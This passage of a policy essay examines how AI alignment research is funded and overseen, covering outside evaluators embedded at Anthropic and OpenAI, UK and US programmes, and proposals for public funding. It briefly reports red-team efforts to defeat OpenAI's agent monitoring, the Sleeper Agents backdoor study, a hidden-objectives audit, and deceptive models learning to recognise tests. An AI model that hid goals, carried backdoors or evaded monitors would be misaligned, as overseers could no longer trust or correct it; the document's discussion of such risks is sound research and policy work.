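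METR does not accept donations made or directed by employees of leading AI companies, according to its page on Every.org, but the companies give it access to their models and free use of them. AVERI, a nonprofit that audits AI companies, has a similar policy. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI took no payment for its audit of Google DeepMind and refuses cash from leading AI companies, but accepts credits for using models from six companies, including DeepMind.

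These rules protect an evaluator's budget better than its access. After a harsh report, METR would probably keep its donors, but the company might not give it access again.

Estimates of total spending are incomplete. The *State of AI Report 2025*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, put that year's spending by 11 American AI safety organisations at about $133 million. The figure leaves out the AI companies' own teams, most university research and everything outside the United States. It is also out of date. METR's new commitments alone equal more than half of it, though METR may spend them over several years.

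The total also depends on what counts as safety research. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Epoch AI measures and forecasts AI progress, which is useful to people who work on safety but is not alignment research.

### The UK's Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. The first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each (UK AI Security Institute, *The Alignment Project*). The funders include British, Canadian and Australian government bodies, foundations, and companies such as Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI committed $7.5 million (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*), about a fifth of the first round's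 funding if all of it went to that round.

The UK government argued that solving alignment would keep Britain competitive and remove a large barrier to AI adoption, the lack of trust. The project has closed to applications, and the institute thinks it is unlikely to run a similar one in 2026.

In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the UK AI Security Institute asked how to design AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions, and how to stop systems that do. Applicants proposed their own projects within these broad questions, and shortlisted applicants spent a few weeks improving their proposals with an expert from the institute. A separate panel then assessed the proposals, so that these experts would not judge projects they had helped to write. Each funder could also score applications by its own criteria, so AI companies in the funding coalition could have had a say over research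 on their own products.

*The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) sets out the terms for successful applicants. The project normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on agreed milestones. It can stop paying or ask for a partial refund if they do not finish. It recommends that projects the institute funds directly last four to six months, and that others last six months to two years. These terms are closer to OSRD's short wartime contracts than to the long, stable funding that Bush wanted in peacetime.

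Researchers own any inventions but give the project a free worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. This licence is broader than the one the American government receives under the Bayh–Dole Act. Start-ups can receive venture capital instead of a grant, in return for a share of the company.

The right to publish is less certain. Funders settle any restrictions case by case, and the institute warned that projects that take venture capital might have to protect commercially sensitive information. A university researcher would therefore need to check the terms before promising a doctoral student that the work could appear in a thesis.

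The project also offers computing power, including up to £5 million in cloud credits, according to DIGIT, and credits for using companies' models. Model credits normally let researchers send questions to a model and read its answers, but not inspect its internal workings or earlier versions from its training. The institute's own staff have priority access to leading models.

### Other government programmes

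Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) belongs to the coalition and also began its own £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, in 2024. The programme aims to develop mathematical guarantees that an AI system will stay within safe limits. At ARIA, a programme director sets the goal and chooses projects to reach it, much as Jeff Marqusee did at the Defense Department.

The European Union's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models sold in Europe, offered contracts worth about €9 million in 2025 for technical help with assessing their risks. METR is among the organisations that assist it. Most of this work is on finding out whether models are dangerous rather than making them safer.

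In the United States, the NSF awarded $10.9 million in 2023 for research on the safety of systems that learn from data, in partnership with Open Philanthropy. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a Defense Department programme on understanding and controlling AI systems, though the recommendation itself provided no funding.

In the letter that opens *Science: A New Golden Age*, the administration's larger plan for science, Kratsios makes preparing research for the "AI revolution" one of his four goals. He means helping scientists use AI and rebuilding laboratories and manufacturing to keep up with it. Trump's letter to him, which the White House printed alongside, names AI as a technology in which the United States should lead the world. Neither letter mentions research on making AI safe. The summary calls for regulators to weigh the benefits of new technologies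 alongside the risks and to test them under controlled conditions, which could include safety tests, though it does not specify them.

Under the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence, the companies also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

### METR at Anthropic

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that until recently outside evaluators often tested only a company's finished model, shortly before its release. By then the company might have been using the model internally for months, and testing the model alone could not show whether the company's monitoring worked. When METR got more access at OpenAI, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks trying to defeat the company's system for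 monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members received company equipment and workspace. They can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes but can require it to remove sensitive information.

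Three weeks later, Anthropic used this power to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

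METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since rivals would value details of how a company speeds up its research. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside experts cannot see that evidence, and might have interpreted it differently than METR did.

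### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had pledged.

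The fullest published terms are in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce. Transluce will spend six weeks from early December examining OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. OpenAI pays for computing power but does not pay Transluce. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited written reasoning. The announcement states that this access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any requests for more access.

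Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that one of these models had deceived its testers, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but it could not tell the public. Yet Apollo Research thinks some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use.

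Apollo Research studies whether AI systems secretly work against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine safety measures during training, testing and internal use. The team will publish two reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the pilot's terms, which allow OpenAI to request redactions of confidential information but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

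Apollo also needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent evidence, before it can publish anything based on conversations with employees. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can report this if it finds evidence in the system's records. If it finds no record and OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, Apollo can only say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule helps prevent Apollo from publishing rumours, but it gives OpenAI control over some evidence from its staff.

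METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful work. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work resembles contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

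| Assessor | What it can publish | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Its conclusions, without a company veto | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Two reports, including what it could not assess | OpenAI can request redactions, and employees' accounts need confirmation |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A report on OpenAI's alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
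| METR at OpenAI | Its own findings | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Some findings as the work proceeds | The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic gives it the widest access, but its first assessment shows that readers may still not see the evidence. METR, Apollo and Transluce can each tell the public when redactions have affected their conclusions. This makes it harder for a company to hide a problem, but readers still have to trust the assessor's judgement of evidence they cannot see.

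## What a public bargain for alignment research would require

AI companies probably pay for most alignment research, and they control much of what outsiders can see. Economists, think tanks and members of Congress have proposed that governments pay for far more of this research. Their proposals are usually clearer about how much to spend than about what researchers and companies would owe the public in return.

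### Published proposals

The largest spending estimates come from *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. He starts from the value of about $10 million that American agencies place on a life when they set safety policy. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's yearly output per head. His main case assumes a single 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone about ten years from now. It also assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of that risk, and that no amount of spending could remove more than half. Under these assumptions, the country should spend 15.8 per cent of its GDP each year on reducing the risk, even if it gives no weight to future generations.

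Jones's figure for how much safety the money buys is a guess. If spending were a fifth as effective, the right amount in his model would be zero. When he ran the model ten million times with randomly varied assumptions, the right amount averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. The model covers every way of reducing the risk, so it supports spending on whatever works rather than on alignment research in particular. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) stresses that money spent on alignment can't be spent on other ways of reducing the risk.

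Other advocates use the wartime atomic bomb project as their benchmark. *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), puts that project's cost at $24 billion in today's dollars, while an article in Lawfare, adjusting for the size of the economy instead of prices, gives the equivalent of $100 billion a year. FAI wants the government to pay for training runs with no obvious commercial value. The public would learn what advanced models can do years before companies found it profitable to build them.

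The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wants a public laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva. The think tank's *CERN for AI* proposes a budget of €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, with trustworthy AI as the main scientific problem. The laboratory would pursue several lines of research at once and publish its results when responsible. Companies could build on the results and, after rigorous screening, contribute money. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, favours something similar, but he writes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that the biggest obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that fits the incentives of companies and countries.

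The most developed American plan, Fist, Khan and colleagues' *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, is much cheaper. Congress would give at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for evaluating AI. CAISI would place staff inside the leading companies and could sign contracts with them, for example to subsidise computing power for their alignment teams. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), a House committee approved a bill in June that would write the centre into law and authorise funding. Congress would still have to appropriate the money, which it often failed to do after authorising large increases for the NSF.

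The *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes the clearest exchange. Companies would receive a tax credit only for safety research spending above the previous year's level. In return, they would publish their findings, with redactions for security, and maintain a published policy on how they handle the risks of more capable models.

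A bill in Congress would create prizes for research on topics including AI safety, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026*. A demonstration that an AI system is safe would be much harder to judge than a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

### The delegation problem, and what differs from 1945

A government that funded alignment research would struggle to choose the right researchers. Few outsiders can judge a proposal about the newest models, and many of the people qualified to do so have worked for an AI company, hope to work for one, or need its permission to use its models. Once funded, researchers could drift towards work that makes models more useful, because it is easier to publish and leads to better-paid jobs. An auditor could check whether researchers reported their experiments honestly. It would be harder to measure the research's success, because its main benefit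 would be preventing accidents, and nobody can count the accidents that didn't happen.

Bush could give public money to universities because they already had much of the talent and he expected companies to neglect basic research. But the best-equipped alignment researchers work for the companies whose products the research is about. The Health Effects Institute, funded jointly by the government and carmakers, is a closer precedent, since carmakers had both money and a stake in research on air pollution.

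The results of alignment research may also speed up AI development. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among safety research, research on more capable models, and customers. In the model, committing computing power to safety before anyone knows how well the research works has little downside, unless the research also advances capability. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the starting risk is lower. Those starting risks are assumptions, so the figures illustrate the argument and do not estimate how much a real policy would improve safety.

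Basic research could take decades to produce benefits under Bush's bargain, but alignment researchers may have much less time. The Institute for Progress (IFP), where Fist and Khan work, reports that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028. IFP also cites a simple METR forecast that AI will do over 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. A student who began a five-year doctorate in 2027 would finish in 2032.

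Even with more time, a funder could not observe success in advance. A vaccine developer can run a trial before selling the vaccine, but nobody can test an AI system that does not exist yet. Once it exists, a failure might do too much damage for anyone to learn from it.

### Paying for what can be measured

Funders who cannot judge quality are tempted to pay for results they can count. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 how this can backfire when a worker has more than one task. A bonus for the task that is easy to measure draws effort away from the others.

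Suppose a researcher has ten units of effort to divide between improving a model's score on a safety benchmark (a standard set of tests) and understanding why the model behaves as it does. The first three units of benchmark work expose crude faults and are worth 6 each to the public. Each further unit mostly just raises the score and is worth 1. Every unit spent on understanding the model is worth 5.

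| Pay | Effort on benchmark | Effort on understanding | Value to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 3 | 7 | 18 + 35 = 53 |
| Bonus for benchmark scores | 10 | 0 | 18 + 7 = 25 |
| Fixed salary, half the effort | 3 | 2 | 18 + 10 = 28 |

On a fixed salary, the researcher gains nothing by favouring either task and can divide her time as the funder asks. With a bonus, she loses money by spending time on understanding, so she stops. The public loses 28, more than half the value of her work, while her benchmark results improve. The last row shows that the public would be better off paying a salary even if she then did only half as much work.

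The example assumes she cares only about money. A researcher who enjoys understanding things would ignore a small bonus, though perhaps not a large one. Holmström and Milgrom also suggested splitting the jobs. A funder could pay one team by results for building and running benchmarks, and pay another a salary to work out why models behave as they do.

### Goals and freedom to choose questions

No published proposal settles all the terms of a public bargain for alignment research, but the history of the social contract for science suggests what to ask for.

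The goal could be as broad as safe AI or as narrow as a score on one test. A broad goal lets almost any project qualify, as the Genesis Mission's did. CFG's *The RAISE trilemma* warns that without focus RAISE, the EU's own plan for a CERN for AI, could become "everything and nothing at once". A narrow goal risks the loss shown in the table.

A more useful goal would be to inform a decision that somebody has to make, such as whether a company may let a model run experiments without a person checking them. Pielke and Byerly also wanted science policy to start from national needs, and to identify problems that research could do little to solve. The military's successes suggest that an agency also needs the power to act on results, since the air force could refuse a jet that did not work. An agency that cannot delay or restrict a model has less use for evidence that the model is dangerous. However,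 tying research to such decisions may lead to the neglect of questions about systems further in the future.

Officials could also choose the questions and leave the methods to researchers, as OSRD did during the war. An op-ed in the Las Vegas Review-Journal calls for a Manhattan Project on neglected approaches to alignment. But the physicists of the 1940s agreed on the basic theory of a chain reaction, and *Manhattan project for aligned AI* argues that even very large sums would not be enough for alignment without a comparable shared understanding.

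This is a reason to let researchers propose their own questions within a broad area, as companies did in the Air Force's more successful open competitions. Researchers with this freedom may choose whatever impresses a future employer, so a funder might limit the freedom to part of the budget, for example by reserving a fifth for work unconnected to any current decision. Weinberg wanted to fund the purest science in a similar way. Isenson's advice to have several funders also applies, since experts in a young field are especially likely to misjudge an unfamiliar idea.

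### Honesty and access to models

The random audits that Dingell and Waxman once considered would be easier in alignment research, because a second team can run the same code on an exact copy of the model. Suppose a rerun always exposes a faked result, and a researcher who is caught loses ten times what the fake would gain them. Rerunning slightly more than one project in ten would then make faking a loss on average. Companies would have to preserve the models that publicly funded papers relied on so that other teams could rerun the work.

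Someone independent would have to do the checking. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes publicly funded institutes, legally insulated from the companies they evaluate. The Baltimore case suggests that an accused researcher should be able to question the experts before anyone announces a verdict, and that junior colleagues like O'Toole need protection when they report a problem. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in 2025, would give some protection to people who report dangers or legal violations involving AI.

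Researchers' ability to find problems in a model depends on how much of it they can inspect. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. One failure is weak evidence, but a bargain that offered researchers only credits for querying a model might rule out some of the most important work.

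A company could instead let researchers work on its premises, or give a copy of the model to a secure government laboratory. A copy would free researchers from the company's daily control, but the model could then be stolen from the laboratory as well as from the company. A public laboratory could also train its own models, but this would be much more expensive, and the laboratory might fall behind the companies.

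The Office of Scientific Research and Development kept stricter patent terms where it had paid for the equipment. A government that subsidised a company's computing power could likewise require the company to give outside researchers access, and forbid it to withdraw that access after a critical report. Current assessors have no such guarantee. However, a company that disliked the condition could avoid it by refusing the subsidy.

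### Do current models keep the research honest?

Sarewitz thinks technology keeps science honest because a jet either flies or does not. Alignment researchers can also test their ideas on a technology. If someone claims to have removed a dangerous behavior from a model, others can try to bring it back. In *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. FAI also sees benefits in releasing models while they are still weak and learning from what goes wrong.

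Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one. Suppose one model in five is deceptive, honest models always pass a certain test, and the test catches 90 per cent of the deceptive ones. About 2 per cent of the models that pass will be deceptive. If more capable models learn to recognise the test, it might catch only 10 per cent of the deceptive ones. The developer would still report a pass for each model the test missed, but about 18 per cent of the models that pass would be deceptive, barely below the 20 per cent before any testing.

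Customers do not fill this gap, because a model that flatters people or hides its mistakes can still sell well. Tests on current models can show that a method fails, but not that it will keep working on later ones. A funder could get somewhat better evidence by asking researchers to register predictions of how their methods will perform on the next model before anyone tests it. Several correct predictions in a row would give some reason to trust the next one, unless the new model was a much bigger advance than those before it.

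### Publication and ownership

The public should normally be able to read research it has paid for, in keeping with the 1985 directive on fundamental research. *Total research transparency would be nice* argues for opening up AI research much further, as part of a proposed arms control agreement with China, so that people can see what is dangerous and stop doing it. But an explanation of how a model works could also help someone build a more powerful one.

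Neither companies nor researchers should decide alone whether a result is too dangerous to publish. A company has commercial reasons to say it is, and a researcher who needs publications has reasons to call it harmless. An independent panel could examine the work in confidence, as the Health Effects Institute did with the disputed air pollution data. The panel could delay a risky paper for, say, six months and publish its reasons, though outsiders would have to trust its judgement during the delay.

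The Bayh–Dole Act suits drugs better than methods. An AI company can adopt a published test for deception without exclusive rights, as companies could have done with the Cohen–Boyer techniques. Inventors could therefore own publicly funded safety methods on condition that every developer gets a free licence. This would make it harder to build a business on selling the methods and would leave little income for the government to share. The licence should take effect automatically, because agencies have been reluctant to use their march-in rights.

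### Length of funding and grounds for ending it

OSRD's short, renewable contracts and the Hughes investigators' long, flexible support are the two obvious models. Many five-year projects begun now would finish too late to matter if the companies' leaders are right about 2028, but if they are wrong, a field funded by six-month contracts will have neglected slower research. A funder could hedge by guaranteeing researchers' salaries for five years and paying for experiments in shorter stages. Some researchers would be idle between projects, but they would not have to reapply for their salaries every year.

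A five-year commitment gives researchers little security if the funder can cancel a grant when its own priorities change, as NIH and the NSF did in 2025. An alignment contract could allow cancellation only for fraud, failure to do the work, or evidence that the project was mainly making models more capable. It might also let a manager like Marqusee stop a project that could no longer inform the decision it was meant for. Someone outside the programme should review it as a whole, since officials may have little reason to close what they built, as with the Princeton fusion experiment.

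An unwelcome result should not be grounds for cancelling the programme. One of Pielke and Byerly's questions for a new contract was how science could "avoid harm to itself if it delivers an unpopular result". Suppose a team found strong evidence that no known method would control a much more capable system. That could be the most useful result the programme ever produced, but it would also be an argument for closing the programme. The team would find the result easier to publish if the contract guaranteed their salaries for another two years.

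### Whether developers should pay

AI companies create the risk, so it seems fair to make them pay for reducing it. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, discuss taxing the costs that AI development imposes on others, including systemic risks from rapid progress. Regulation could also force companies to spend more on safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models an AI company that supplies competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use chatbots. The supplier may invest too little in safety because it does not receive the full value of the improvement. A minimum standard raises the investment, though a very strict one could drive the supplier out of the market. The model covers ordinary errors, such as bad legal advice, but not catastrophes.

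Liability works badly for catastrophes because a company can lose no more than it is worth. If a company worth $500 billion takes a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $50 billion. The company's own expected loss is only $5 billion, so it would have reason to ignore nine tenths of the expected harm.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government could require companies to use a set share of their computing power for safety research, ideally done in the open. This would increase the amount of research, but the companies would still choose the questions and employ the researchers. A regulator would also have to decide which work counted as safety research, and it would need independent research to do that well.

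A levy would let developers fund safety research without choosing which projects get the money. Jones asks whether the government should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on this research. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) opposes using a tax on computing power to slow AI and favours helping workers adapt instead, but its argument is mainly about jobs. A 1 per cent levy on $100 billion of annual chip sales would raise $1 billion a year, more than twenty times the first funding round of Britain's Alignment Project, and should have little effect on how fast companies build.

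### Whether public money would subsidise them

Public money could pay for research that companies would have done anyway. The historical evidence is mixed. Sematech's members apparently cut their own research, but Moretti and colleagues found that defence research led companies to spend more on theirs.

ARI's tax credit would avoid some of this waste by covering only increases in spending, but a company could exploit the rule. A company that spent $100 million on safety research every year would get no credit, while one that alternated between $60 million and $140 million would spend the same on average and claim credit on $80 million every second year. Comparing each year's spending with the company's previous highest would stop this, though a company might then avoid spending unusually heavily in any one year because that would make later credits harder to get.

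*Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025) offers a simpler principle: public money for AI research should go to problems that large companies cannot or will not address. Applied to alignment, this would favour tests that developers cannot practise for, attempts to repeat developers' results, and studies that might embarrass them. A company would still benefit from a method that everyone could use, but so would its rivals and the public.

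### Political control

Researchers who depended less on companies might come to depend more on politicians. Scientific American reported that at a 2026 House hearing where Kratsios promoted the Genesis Mission, members questioned him about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that had been slow to go out. Politicians would be especially tempted to interfere in alignment research, because it requires someone to say how a model ought to behave. An administration could call a model misaligned because it disliked the model's answers about immigration, and fund only researchers who agreed.

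The kind of legal insulation that *The Benchmark Ceiling* calls for would help, but it can fail, as it did for the National Science Board. Keeping the research funder separate from any agency that can restrict models would at least give politicians less to gain by capturing it. The money could also come from several governments and private donors, as it does for the Alignment Project. Chatham House notes that CERN's members pooled their money and expertise to do physics on a scale that few could have managed alone.

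Having several sponsors did not save American physicists from cuts in the 1990s, but those sponsors answered to the same president and Congress. The British, Canadian and Australian governments are less likely to withdraw support from a line of research in the same year.
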